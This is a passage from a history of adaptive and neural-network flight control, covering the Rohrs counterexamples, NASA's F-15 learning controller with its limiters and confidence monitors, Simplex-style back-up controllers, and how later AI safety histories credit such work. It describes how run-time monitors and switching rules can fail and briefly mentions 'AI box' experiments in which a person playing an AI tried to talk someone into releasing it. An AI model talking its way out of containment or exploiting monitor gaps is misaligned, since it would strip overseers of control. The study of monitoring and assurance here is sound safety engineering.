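Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They had published a first answer two years earlier in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, where they simulated the electrical fault as a sudden loss of 80 per cent of the right-hand tail surface's effectiveness. With a reconstruction of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted sideways, spun and dived, and the gain began to oscillate. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings early in the flight or the pilot's recovery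 from the spin. When they substituted a controller with a Lyapunov stability proof, the simulated aircraft completed its manoeuvre.

Dydek and his co-authors concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but they simulated only one fault, which is too little to support that conclusion. Their controller accounts for the limit on how far a control surface can move, but in the dive the surfaces had also reached the limit on how fast they could move. Dydek and his co-authors reconstructed the order of events from the radio transcript, whereas Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, worked with reconstructed flight data. They emphasized failures of power and instruments and their effect on the pilot's decisions, which a better control law might not have changed.

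### The Rohrs counterexamples

The MH-96 had no stability proof. By the early 1980s, theorists had proved stability for a wide class of adaptive controllers. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined what happened to these controllers when the model was slightly wrong. Other researchers usually cite the 1985 version by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

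Their example machine is

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u,$$

where $s$ stands for taking the rate of change. The first factor is the machine used as an example above, with $a = -1$ and $b = 2$, and the reference model, $3/(s+3)$, is also the same. The second factor is the part the designer leaves out, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics. It might describe a motor that takes a moment to respond. It makes no difference to a steady input and adds a lag of only about 0.13 seconds, while the modelled part has a lag of one second.

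A designer who ignores the second factor gets the ideal gains of 1 and 1.5, and the real machine is comfortably stable with them. The first-order machine is stable for any positive $k_y$, but a standard stability test shows that the real machine's output oscillates with growing amplitude once $k_y$ exceeds about 17. At that limit, the output oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles per second.

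The unmodelled part would be harmless if the gain stayed near 1, but a small disturbance is enough to move it. Suppose the command is zero, so that the model's output settles at zero and $e = y$. The update rule for the feedback gain becomes

$$\dot k_y = \gamma y^2.$$

The gain changes at the rate $\gamma y^2$, which is never negative, so if a vibration or a noisy sensor keeps disturbing $y$, the gain can only rise. With $\gamma = 1$ and a disturbance that holds the average of $y^2$ at 0.01, the gain goes from 1 to 17 in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. For most of that time the machine seems to be working well. Once the gain passes 17, $y$ oscillates with growing amplitude, which makes the gain rise even faster.

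A command can have the same effect. One command in the example was a constant 0.3 plus a sine wave of amplitude 1.85 at 16.1 radians per second. At this frequency the combined lags make the output move in the opposite direction to the input. The update rules depend on the assumption that more control brings the output closer to the model's. Here more control moves the output further away, so both gains keep rising until the system is unstable.

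In a 1983 report, Rohrs and colleagues traced such failures to two "infinite-gain operators" in the error equations, parts where a small input can produce an unlimited output. This can happen because the update rules add up even a tiny error for as long as it lasts.

None of this contradicts the Lyapunov proof, which assumed a first-order machine without disturbances. In Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's terms, that assumption, φ, was false. Unlike a fixed controller, the learning controller moved itself from gains where φ was close enough to true to gains where the lag missing from the model was decisive. A fixed controller's model need only be accurate enough at one setting, but an adaptive controller's model has to be accurate enough at every setting that learning can reach, under every command and disturbance it may meet. Gordon's agents could check a change before adopting it, but the gains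 here change continuously, with no pause for a check.

Russell and colleagues called adaptive control theory highly relevant to verifying AI systems but added that it faces the same difficulties, because designers only partly know the environment in which such systems operate.

### Limits on what the controller may learn

The course text *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites examples of instability from Egardt in 1979 and from Ioannou and Kokotovic in 1983, as well as those from Rohrs and colleagues. It describes how some researchers responded by analysing how much model error the existing designs could tolerate, while others changed the update rules. The common changes each prevent the slow rise in the gain in a different way.

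A dead zone stops the learning when the error is small. If disturbances never push $y$ further than 0.2 from the model's value, the controller can ignore errors below 0.2, and the gain stays where it is. However, an error of up to 0.2 may then remain permanently, even without disturbances. The engineer must also know in advance how large the disturbances can be, because larger ones than expected will make the gain rise again.

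Parameter projection keeps each gain within a range the engineer chooses. An upper limit of 10 on $k_y$ would keep it well below 17. But the engineer must know a range that contains the ideal gains, and damage can move them out of it. If the control surface loses 95 per cent of its effect, $b$ falls from 2 to 0.1 and the ideal $k_y$ rises from 1 to 20. The real machine would now be stable at that gain, since its limit has risen to about 340, but projection still holds $k_y$ to at most 10, so the controller cannot fully adapt to the kind of change it was meant to handle.

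Leakage adds a term that constantly pulls the gains back towards zero:

$$\dot k_y = \gamma e y - \sigma k_y.$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$ and the same disturbance as before, the gain levels off at 10. With half as much leakage it would level off at 20, which is too high, so the engineer again needs some idea of the disturbance. Leakage also makes the gains drift from values the controller has already learned. During a long constant command of 1, the pair of gains in the example drifts from 1 and 1.5 to about −0.25 and 0.25. The tracking error stays tiny because this pair also satisfies $k_r = k_y + 0.5$. But the machine then responds to the next command six times more slowly than the model until the gains readapt.

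### Did the counterexamples refute adaptive control?

The 1985 paper appeared with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström because, the editor explained, it had stirred discussion among specialists for years. The prevailing reply in the field was that the counterexamples showed a need for robust design and did not refute adaptive control. There is a good case for this reply, since a fixed controller with a gain of 20 would fail on the same machine, and nobody would conclude from this that feedback doesn't work. The fault lay in update rules that put no limit on the gain, and engineers could change those rules.

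Keeping the gain below 17 is not a complete proof of stability, since a system can be stable at every fixed gain and still become unstable while the gain is changing. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues note in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that most of the solutions from the 1980s and 1990s were qualitative, or held only near a particular operating point, and often required persistent excitation. They proved that with projection the whole system stays bounded for any reference input, for machines with one controlled quantity and a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. Their result came 28 years after the journal version of Rohrs's paper, and it is weaker than the original stability result, in which the error went to zero.

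In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues had used projection for linear machines whose states can all be measured, with autonomous flight in mind. In other cases, the guarantees usually hold only up to some threshold. *Model Reference Adaptive Control with Linear-like Closed-loop Behavior* (2021) presents a controller that tolerates slow changes in the machine, occasional jumps and unmodelled dynamics, provided these are small enough. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the guarantees no longer hold from every starting point once designers allow for unmodelled dynamics and for limits on states and inputs.

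The threshold matters most when engineers replace the simple equation for the machine with a neural network. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of nonlinear machines as long as the unmodelled part stays below a threshold $\delta_0$. A deeper or wider network may leave less of the machine unmodelled, which makes the proof's assumptions more realistic. But a larger network can also react more sharply to small changes in its input, which lowers $\delta_0$, so the proof tolerates less error.

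## Neural networks in flight: monitors, limits and back-up controllers

From 1999 until the late 2000s, NASA flew neural networks in the control system of a modified F-15 fighter, although its engineers could not verify in advance everything the networks might do. NASA wanted the networks to keep damaged aircraft flyable. Pilots have landed some severely damaged aircraft, but in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues attributed most of these landings to great skill and luck, and hoped that adaptive control would reduce the need for both.

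An ordinary flight controller tolerates moderate changes in the aircraft but not extreme ones. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep without a matching transfer of fuel. Nobody can predict every kind of damage, so NASA wanted a controller that could adjust to damage in flight. To make this safe enough to fly, the engineers relied on separate software that limited the neural network's output and could disconnect the network.

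### A network trained for the wrong engines

The first network was trained entirely on the ground, and its weights stayed fixed in flight. It replaced the large tables of aerodynamic data that engineers use in simulators. The network took the aircraft's speed, the positions of its control surfaces and its angle to the oncoming air, and calculated numbers such as how strongly the nose pitches when that angle changes. A conventional controller then used these numbers to set its gains.

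*Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that the engineers had trained this network on data for square engine nozzles, while the aircraft had round ones. They discovered the mistake only after the 1999 flights, in which the aircraft handled worse than expected in pitch. Comparing the network with its training data could not have exposed the mistake, because the data were for the wrong nozzles. After an early series of 15 flights, NASA told FlightGlobal that the system worked extremely well but "overshot a bit" in pitch.

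When NASA revived the project in 2001, the team left the mistake in place as a test. They added an algorithm that estimated the aerodynamic numbers from flight data, and a second network that learned how these estimates differed from the stored values. If the additions worked, they would find and correct the effect of the nozzles.

In the summer of 2003, the second network learned in flight, but the team only recorded its output, which had no influence on the aircraft. The network learned from an estimate only after a program had checked the estimate's variance, the amount of information in the data, and whether the result persisted. The team cut the number of estimated quantities from 26 to 13 because the pilot's inputs moved several control surfaces together, which made their effects hard to separate.

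An automatic manoeuvre avoided this problem by moving the control surfaces at different frequencies for 15 seconds. In two such manoeuvres, the algorithm corrected the stored value for the effect of angle of attack on pitching by 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half of that value. Its corrections for the effect on vertical force were less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. When Williams-Hayes put the corrections into a simulator, it behaved more like the real aircraft. The predicted handling also improved from the middle of three standard levels to the best.

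This was a cautious way to try out a learning component, but the network's output could not affect the data it learned from, so the flights did not show how it would behave when connected to the controls. A connected network's output changes how the aircraft moves, and so changes what the network learns next.

### What the 2006 network could change

The version that did control the aircraft flew in 2006. Williams-Hayes (2005), in *Flight Test Implementation of a Second Generation Intelligent Flight Control System*, described it and its simulation results before the flights. It made no attempt to estimate aerodynamic numbers or identify the damage. A reference model set the response the pilot should get, and a conventional controller worked out how to produce it. Three small networks then added corrections to the roll, pitch and yaw commands. Each correction was a weighted sum of inputs $b_i$,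 such as the pitch error or the roll command:

$$U_{ad} = \sum_i w_i b_i$$

The pitch network had 7 weights, the roll network 6 and the yaw network 10, so the learning part of the controller consisted of 23 adjustable numbers. With $e$ for the error signal, each weight changed according to

$$\dot w_i = -G\,\bigl(e\,b_i + L\,|e|\,w_i\bigr),$$

where $G$ sets the speed of learning. The term with $L$ is a form of leakage, pulling the weight back towards zero. If $b_i$ never exceeds 1 in size and $L$ is 0.5, for example, the weight cannot grow beyond 2, because past that point the pull is stronger than any push from the error. Unlike ordinary leakage, this pull disappears when the error does, so a weight that has removed the error stays where it is.

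The networks could use these weights to change the effective gains of the conventional controller, add a constant correction to rebalance the aircraft, or use a command in one axis to correct another. If a damaged tail made the aircraft pitch whenever the pilot rolled it, the pitch network could learn to counteract that motion.

The engineers also put fixed limits on the weights and added dead zones. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres with a healthy aircraft in the simulator and set each dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors they observed.

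In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights of such a controller remain bounded. But a bounded error can still oscillate enough to make an aircraft very hard to fly.

### Limiting the output

The F-15's flight control system had four redundant channels, but the networks ran on a single computer. The engineers worried most about a hardover, in which a fault makes the computer command a large, sudden movement of a control surface and keep commanding it. The pilot required that disconnecting the network never change vertical acceleration by more than 2 g, or sideways acceleration by more than 0.5 g, from trimmed flight.

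*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the monitors that ran in the redundant flight computers. One monitor disconnected the network if the aircraft left a permitted range of speed, height, attitude, rotation or acceleration. In the simulator, this monitor did not give enough protection. When the engineers inserted a hardover in pitch, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never disconnected the network, because the sideways acceleration did not reach its limit.

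Once a measured quantity crosses its limit, it may be too late to prevent damage, as with the gas turbine simulated by Hans and colleagues. NASA's engineers therefore added a monitor, which they called a floating limiter, to check the network's commands before the aircraft had time to respond.

The floating limiter places a window around the current command. Inside the window, the network can change the command at any speed. The window re-centres on the command, but only slowly. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter holds it there and signals the network to stop learning. The limiter disconnects the network if the command stays at the edge for too long, or immediately if the command leaves a wider fixed range.

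For pitch with the tail surface frozen in its normal position, Larson and colleagues list a window size of 52 degrees per second squared. The window could eventually move by 90 of these units each second. The network could stay at the window's edge for 0.1 seconds, and the fixed range ended at 300.

Suppose the window extends by 52 on each side, and a fault makes the command jump from 0 to 250. The limiter lets through 52 at first. In the next tenth of a second the window moves by 9, so the command reaches about 61 before the limiter disconnects the network. If the network instead raises its command steadily from 0 to 250 over three seconds, the window can keep up and the limiter lets the whole command through. A damaged aircraft may need a large correction like this to fly level.

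With the floating limiter, the same simulated hardover in pitch produced a peak of about 2.3 g. The engineers checked the limiter by simulating a hardover at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 simulations. If any simulation put more than 80 per cent of the design limit load on part of the aircraft, the engineers flew the manoeuvre only if further analysis showed that the simulated stick movements had contributed to the load.

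In some simulations of the largest failures, the limiter disconnected the network within a few time steps even though the network was working properly. A severe failure calls for a large, fast correction, which can be hard to distinguish from a network fault by size and speed alone.

### The crew's part

Pilots could not switch the network on by accident. Engaging it with a simulated failure took as many as 14 switch and button presses. The control room cleared each selection, the pilot or flight test engineer confirmed it aloud, and the control room then checked it on its instruments. The pilot had three ways to disengage the system.

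The team also restricted where and how the aircraft flew. They had planned supersonic tests but dropped them because of design difficulties and limited resources. They tested only a small fraction of the roughly 450 configurations that the cockpit controls allowed. They flew the network first without failures, then with mild ones and finally with more severe ones. For the formation tests, they left twice the width of an aircraft between the F-15 and its partner in case the system disengaged unexpectedly.

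As a safeguard, the engineers planned to run a model on board that would calculate the stress on the aircraft's structure, because simulated damage produced unusual combinations of control positions. The model needed more memory than the flight computer had, so they ran it in the control room instead. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough to use as an automatic monitor anyway, since the team had to keep adjusting its limits after flights.

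### Flying with simulated damage

The team simulated two kinds of failure. One involved the canards, extra control surfaces in front of the wings that had to move with the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air to keep it stable. The engineers could multiply this movement by a chosen number. At 1 the aircraft behaved normally, and at −0.5 the canards moved half as far as they should, in the wrong direction.

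Two pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. At −0.5, the first pilot's rating for precise formation flying improved from 3 to 2 with the network on, and the second pilot's improved from 4 to 2. But in a 3 g turn behind another aircraft, the second pilot found that the network helped slightly in pitch and made roll control worse.

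Bosworth measured how close more severe settings brought the aircraft to instability. Without the network, the strength of the pitch control loop could fall by about 46 per cent at a setting of −0.5 before the aircraft became unstable, but by only about 7 per cent at −1.75. Adaptation improved these margins, but the weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred. The learning rule reduced tracking errors and contained no measure of the stability margin, so once the errors were small enough, nothing in the rule would increase the margin further.

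The other failure was harder for the network. The F-15 controls both pitch and roll with two movable tail surfaces, called stabilators. The engineers froze the left one at its normal position, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Pulling the stick then produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that a pull on the stick actually caused more roll than pitch. These are the ratings for precise formation flying, where both pilots had given the healthy aircraft a 2:

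| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2 degrees | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4 degrees | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

A rating of 7 is in the worst of the three handling levels. In both of those tests, the second pilot got into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's movements and each correction adds to the next error.

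Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to particular weights. The pitch network had learned to use the roll command to reduce unwanted pitching, which worked but distorted the aircraft's response in roll. In a model of the aircraft, the roll response returned to normal when they changed one weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5, the largest magnitude the limits allowed. Even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone that the engineers had added to prevent harmful learning, so the network did not make this change in flight.

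The pilots were adapting too. Flying without the network, the first pilot rated the frozen surface 5 the first time and 3 on a later flight. Pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This left the network less to improve, and may also have affected its learning, since pitch and roll now changed together. Bomben and colleagues suggested bringing in guest pilots who had not practised on the milder failures. With only two pilots and a few ratings for each condition, the tests are better evidence of how the network could fail than of how much it helped on average.

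Bomben and colleagues also reported that the system needed a great deal of tuning to work across its range of flight conditions. The engineers had tuned the network for failures they had chosen, and Bomben and colleagues acknowledged that the need for tuning contradicted the promise of coping with unforeseen failures.

### Why the weights grew, and the redesign

Burken and colleagues found a deeper fault in the 2006 design. One of the network's inputs was the conventional controller's correction, which the controller calculated from the same error that drove the learning. The input $b_i$ and the error $e$ therefore usually had the same sign. Their product in the learning rule was usually positive whichever way the aircraft was off course, so the weight tended to grow in one direction only. The gain in Rohrs's example rose slowly for much the same reason.

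A delay made this worse, because commands took four or five time steps, about a twentieth of a second, to pass between the network's computer and the flight computers. The delay caused errors that no value of the weight could remove, so the weight kept growing until the aircraft oscillated. The oscillation then increased the error, which made the weight grow faster. The engineers had needed the weight limits and large dead zones partly to contain this process.

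The redesigned version left out the troublesome input. It also replaced the 23 dead zones with one for each axis, so that the weights in an axis would start and stop learning together. Burken and colleagues report that, in flight with a failed control surface, it performed significantly better than the 2006 version or no adaptation.

People made the improvement by studying flight records and changing the design. The 2006 network could not detect that one of its inputs was a poor choice.

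### Measuring the network's confidence

A limiter can stop a violent command, but it cannot detect a command that is smooth, moderate and wrong. Johann Schumann and Pramod Gupta, who worked on the problem at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed in 2004 to monitor how certain the network's output was. Their method treats each weight as an estimate with a margin of error and calculates how uncertain the output is as a result. For a weighted sum whose weights have independent standard errors $s_i$, the standard error of the output is

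$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2 s_i^2}.$$

Suppose a network has learned from a long straight flight. The error in its weight for pitch is only 0.1, but the error in its weight for roll is 0.5. While the aircraft flies straight, the pitch input is 1, the roll input is 0 and the output's error is 0.1. When the pilot starts to roll and the roll input also becomes 1, the output's error rises to about 0.51. A monitor could then warn the pilot or reduce the network's influence before the network's output is visibly wrong.

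Yan Liu, Bojan Cukic and colleagues at West Virginia University worked on monitors for the earlier F-15 network that learned aerodynamic corrections. One learns a boundary around the data from normal flight and raises an alarm when new data fall outside it. Another uses the network's past errors on similar inputs to estimate how far to trust each output.

These monitors can detect that a network is in unfamiliar conditions or has learned from too little data, but not that the data were wrong. A network trained on plenty of consistent measurements for square nozzles could have a very small calculated error even on an aircraft with round ones. An alarm also helps only if there is a safe response to it. If damage has just changed the aircraft, a working network should be receiving unfamiliar data.

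Brian Taylor's *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (2006) treats such monitors as one part of a larger programme of checks. Taylor worked at the Institute for Scientific Research in West Virginia, which had built the network software into the F-15's control laws. The book adapts ordinary software practice to neural networks, with chapters on analysing hazards, generating tests automatically and extracting readable rules from a trained network so that reviewers can compare them with the requirements. Rule extraction suits a network that has finished learning, but the rules may soon be out of date if the weights change in flight, so the book also covers checks that run during operation.

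### A simple controller behind a complex one

NASA's engineers could disconnect their network because the F-15 had a conventional controller to fall back on. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general form of this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine as long as a simple, thoroughly verified one could still take over safely. Sha's example from aviation was the Boeing 777, whose back-up control laws came from the older 747.

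The switching rule depends on the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the machine to safety without breaking a limit. Engineers can find such a region with a Lyapunov function $V$ for the simple controller. They choose a number $c$ such that no state with $V(x) \le c$ breaks a limit. Since $V$ falls whenever the simple controller is running, a machine that starts inside this region stays there under that controller. The complex controller may do anything that keeps the machine inside the region.

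In a hypothetical example of the rule, a learning controller flies a drone that is descending at 20 metres per second, and the switching program checks the situation every tenth of a second. The simple controller can slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs $v^2/(2a) = 400/10 = 40$ metres to stop the drone.

The switching program must hand over control at about 44 metres rather than 40, because the learning controller might accelerate the drone downwards before the next check, also by 5 metres per second every second. The drone would then lose about 2 metres of height and reach 20.5 metres per second, from which it needs about 42 metres to stop. Above 44 metres, the drone can still stop in time after a tenth of a second of the worst possible command, so nobody needs to verify the learning controller to know that the drone will not hit the ground.

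This guarantee depends on the height measurement. Suppose the altimeter reads 3 metres too high. At a true height of 42 metres it shows 45, and the program leaves the learning controller in charge. If that controller accelerates downwards, the drone will be just under 40 metres up at the next check and will need 42 metres to stop. The engineers can add 3 metres to the threshold if they know the error can't be larger. Each allowance like this makes the program take over earlier, so the drone spends less time under the learning controller, which flies it better.

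Damage is a more serious problem. If the drone loses half its ability to slow down, it needs 80 metres to stop, but the switching program still relies on the old stopping distance and waits until 44 metres. A recovery region is valid only for the machine that engineers analysed, but NASA wanted its learning controller for aircraft that had changed in ways nobody had analysed.

The failures in the F-15 tests were simulated, so disconnecting the research system returned the crew to an ordinary aircraft with a working tail. If an aircraft were really damaged, the conventional controller might be unable to keep it in the air, and disconnecting the network could then be more dangerous than leaving it connected.

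Engineers now routinely use this approach, usually called run-time assurance, for machines that stay close to the condition in which they were analysed. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM published a practice for unmanned aircraft that uses monitors and back-up functions to keep the behaviour of complex software within limits. The back-up policies in safe exploration follow the same idea, but some learn the recovery behaviour from data and so lose part of the simplicity that Sha relied on.

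### What certification still lacked

NASA could accept the risks of flying one research aircraft with trained test pilots, but an airliner manufacturer would have to convince a regulator. Developers of airborne software normally trace every requirement to code and tests, then freeze the program. A controller that learns in flight can keep the same code, but its behaviour depends on weights that may take values nobody has tested.

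In 2004, Stephen Jacklin of NASA Ames and colleagues described the difficulties of certifying adaptive flight control software. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), Jacklin noted that no truly adaptive controller with a learning algorithm had entered commercial service. He wrote that there was no agreed certification process, and that engineers needed better methods to show that learning would be stable and settle quickly enough. They also lacked measures of how well an adaptive controller performs outside normal conditions.

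The F-15 programme had run into several of these gaps. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no established measure of how much unwanted roll a pilot can tolerate when trying to pitch, so they could not quantify how severe a failure was or how far the network had repaired it. Bomben and colleagues noted that the standards for aircraft simulation did not cover how a control surface meant for one axis affects motion about another, an effect that matters most when half the tail has stopped moving.

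Regulators have since made more progress with networks that stop learning before they enter service than with those that continue to learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes the two. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency that year covered models that developers freeze before approval and left learning in operation for later. The network that NASA flew in 1999 belongs to the easier class, even though it had learned from the wrong data. The 2006 network continued to learn in operation, and neither document offered a complete route to approval for such networks.

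## What later histories and research agendas credit

By the end of 2008, engineers and AI researchers had published proofs, simulations and flight tests on how to keep agents from doing damage. To check whether later accounts of AI safety leave this work out, a reader can look at how they cover the years before 2010 and which works they cite.

Later authors may omit an older work or cite it without explaining what was in it. This section counts the work as credited only if a reader learns what the earlier researchers did and how it bears on the problem.

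### Five documents

Three of the five documents compared here contain history. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and co-authors, 2023), a book chapter, traces research on preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. The *Timeline of AI safety*, a web page, lists events beginning with the legend of a golem. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a long survey, opens with a short account of earlier concerns. The other two documents are research agendas, published by Russell and colleagues in 2015 and by Amodei and colleagues in 2016.

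These five sources are not a random sample. The agendas matter because they reached many researchers. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on the first, and the timeline describes the second as a landmark. The chapter and the survey attracted attention partly because they seemed to omit the older work. The comparison can therefore show that the omission occurs and what form it takes, but not how common it is. It can also disprove the claim that the field completely forgot Weld and Etzioni, since one agenda that cites them is enough.

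| Document | Kind | Account of work before 2010 | Engineering work cited from before 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden, 2023 | History | Mostly speculation before 2000, formal work from the 2000s | None | Absent |
| *Timeline of AI safety*, undated | List of events | Speculation and fiction from 1950 to 2000 | None in the entries up to 2008 | Absent |
| Shi and colleagues, 2024 | Introduction to a survey | Earlier concerns largely speculative and theoretical | None | Absent |
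| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Agenda | AI research mostly neutral about the purpose of its techniques | Weld and Etzioni, Spears, Taylor, a textbook on adaptive control | Mostly cited without content |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Agenda | Much work on safe exploration, less on side effects | Weld and Etzioni, Abbeel and Ng, robust MDPs, reachability analysis | Some credited, some cited without content |

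### How the 1990s became an age of speculation

Burden and his co-authors write that most thought about alignment or human-level AI before 2000 was "extremely speculative". This is fair for human-level AI. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views, and neither Good nor Vinge offered a testable method.

For alignment, the description fits badly with the same chapter's definition, which counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A softbot that protects the files its user wants protected meets that definition, as does an office assistant that keeps its user's meetings out of the lunch hour. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, but the chapter doesn't name any from engineering.

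Burden and his co-authors date the beginning of formal work on existential safety to the 2000s, when researchers began to reason about AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. Their account of that decade focuses mainly on Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Weld and Etzioni published formal definitions of harm in 1994. In the same year, Heger questioned whether an agent should maximise expected value and gave a learning algorithm for an agent that does not.

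The chapter's 82 notes cite about fourteen works from before 2010, ranging from Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on communication to Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives that AI systems may develop. None comes from planning, reinforcement learning, formal verification or control engineering. The notes don't cite either of the two agendas, so a reader cannot reach Weld and Etzioni through the agendas.

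The omission is hard to defend on the grounds that a robot that hits a wall does not threaten humanity, because the chapter's scope is wider for recent years. It covers a set of grid worlds from 2017 for testing safe exploration and side effects, and a simulator from 2019 in which an agent has to move around hazards. Burden and his co-authors point out that such tests also help with self-driving cars and with robots that work near people. They credit penalties for side effects to papers from 2018 to 2020. If a simulated agent that learns to avoid hazards belongs in the history in 2019, then so does the simulated robot that Singh and colleagues trained to avoid walls in 1993.

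The timeline is harder to defend on grounds of scope, because its compilers define AI safety broadly, as the field focused on reducing risks from AI. For the years before 2000, they tried to include fiction and scientific speculation as comprehensively as possible. This produced 23 entries, nine of them for works of fiction or legend, including *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Their summary describes 1950 to 2000 as a period of scientific speculation and fictional portrayals, but it is not evidence about the period, because speculation and fiction were what they were looking for.

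Their list goes from Vinge's 1993 essay to a 1996 book by Blay Whitby, omitting the 1994 work by Weld and Etzioni and by Heger. It does include a 1987 article in which Mitchell Waldrop called for a theory and practice of machine ethics in the spirit of Asimov's laws. Weld and Etzioni supplied definitions and an algorithm in that spirit seven years later.

From 2000 on, the compilers were more selective and chose commentary that was notable or that had changed the discussion in particular communities. For 2002, they list two "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it. They don't list Perkins and Barto's proof or Pynadath and Tambe's algorithm, both from that year. For four entries they cite a 2013 blog post on earlier work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, so part of the list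 relies on a source from the tradition it describes.

Shi and colleagues trace concern about intelligent machines to a 1950 work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. They call earlier concerns largely speculative and theoretical, because no highly capable AI systems existed, and contrast them with the concrete risks of language models. That description reasonably fits warnings about superhuman machines, but not the engineers' concerns, which often came from systems in operation. A software office assistant had cancelled its user's meeting with a division director, and a deadlock had stopped the program in charge of a spacecraft. Neither system was highly capable by today's standards, but both could do damage because people had put them in charge of real tasks.

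A survey of language models need not cover spacecraft, but this survey's sentence about earlier concerns is not limited to language models. A reader could easily take it to mean that nobody had yet faced a practical problem of this kind.

### Where the agendas put Weld and Etzioni

At the start of their section on computer science, Russell and colleagues quote Weld and Etzioni's warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone finds a credible way to make them safe. The warning helps explain the growing interest in systems with strong guarantees. Russell and colleagues do not mention that Weld and Etzioni went on to propose such a way, and neither dont-disturb nor restore appears in the agenda.

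"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the agenda by Amodei and colleagues, cites Weld and Etzioni near the end, in its section on related efforts. The citation is in a paragraph on other calls for safety work, alongside the 2015 open letter and informal posts by two of the agenda's co-authors. A single sentence says that Weld and Etzioni propose looking for ways to formalise Asimov's First Law and focus mainly on classical planning. This is accurate but incomplete, because their paper already contained two formal definitions.

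The citation is also far from the section on side effects, where a reader would need it. Amodei and colleagues begin that section by suggesting that designers often want something like "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Weld and Etzioni's planner performs a task subject to constraints on the environment, though a person has to write them down. The section credits Armstrong with an informal discussion of the problem but does not mention the planner. In their overview, Amodei and colleagues say there is less prior work on side effects than on safe exploration.

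Amodei and colleagues had a good reason to look for something different, since they wanted a robot to avoid harm without anyone listing everything it should leave alone. Even so, the 1994 paper would have been useful to readers of that section because it makes a distinction they do not discuss, between harm that justifies refusing an order and mess that the agent should clean up afterwards.

Later work gives little help in finding the earliest formal treatment of side effects. The earliest source that Burden and his co-authors cite for side-effect penalties dates from 2018. The earliest in the side-effects section of the 2016 agenda is Armstrong's 2012 post. The agenda does cite a source from 1994, but only in its second-last section, in a sentence that doesn't mention side effects.

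### Control theory gets more credit than planning

The same section on side effects does draw on engineering work from before 2010. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising an agent for how far its actions change the future, compared with doing nothing. They point out that doing nothing can cause harm, as when a robot stops while carrying a heavy box. One could instead start from a policy known to be safe but that performs poorly, and then look for improvements. They compare this approach to two existing lines of research and cite four papers published between 1999 and 2005.

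One of these lines is reachability analysis, which control engineers use to calculate sets of states like the recovery region in Sha's Simplex architecture. In their section on unfamiliar situations, Amodei and colleagues explain that an agent can pursue performance as long as a known, cautious policy can always get it to safety. This counts as credit because they explain what the method does and why it matters for learning agents, although they do not cite Sha.

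The other line of work, on robust MDPs, is by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Amodei and colleagues cite it for the idea of improving on a reliable policy, but they don't explain its central technique, planning for the least favourable model in a set.

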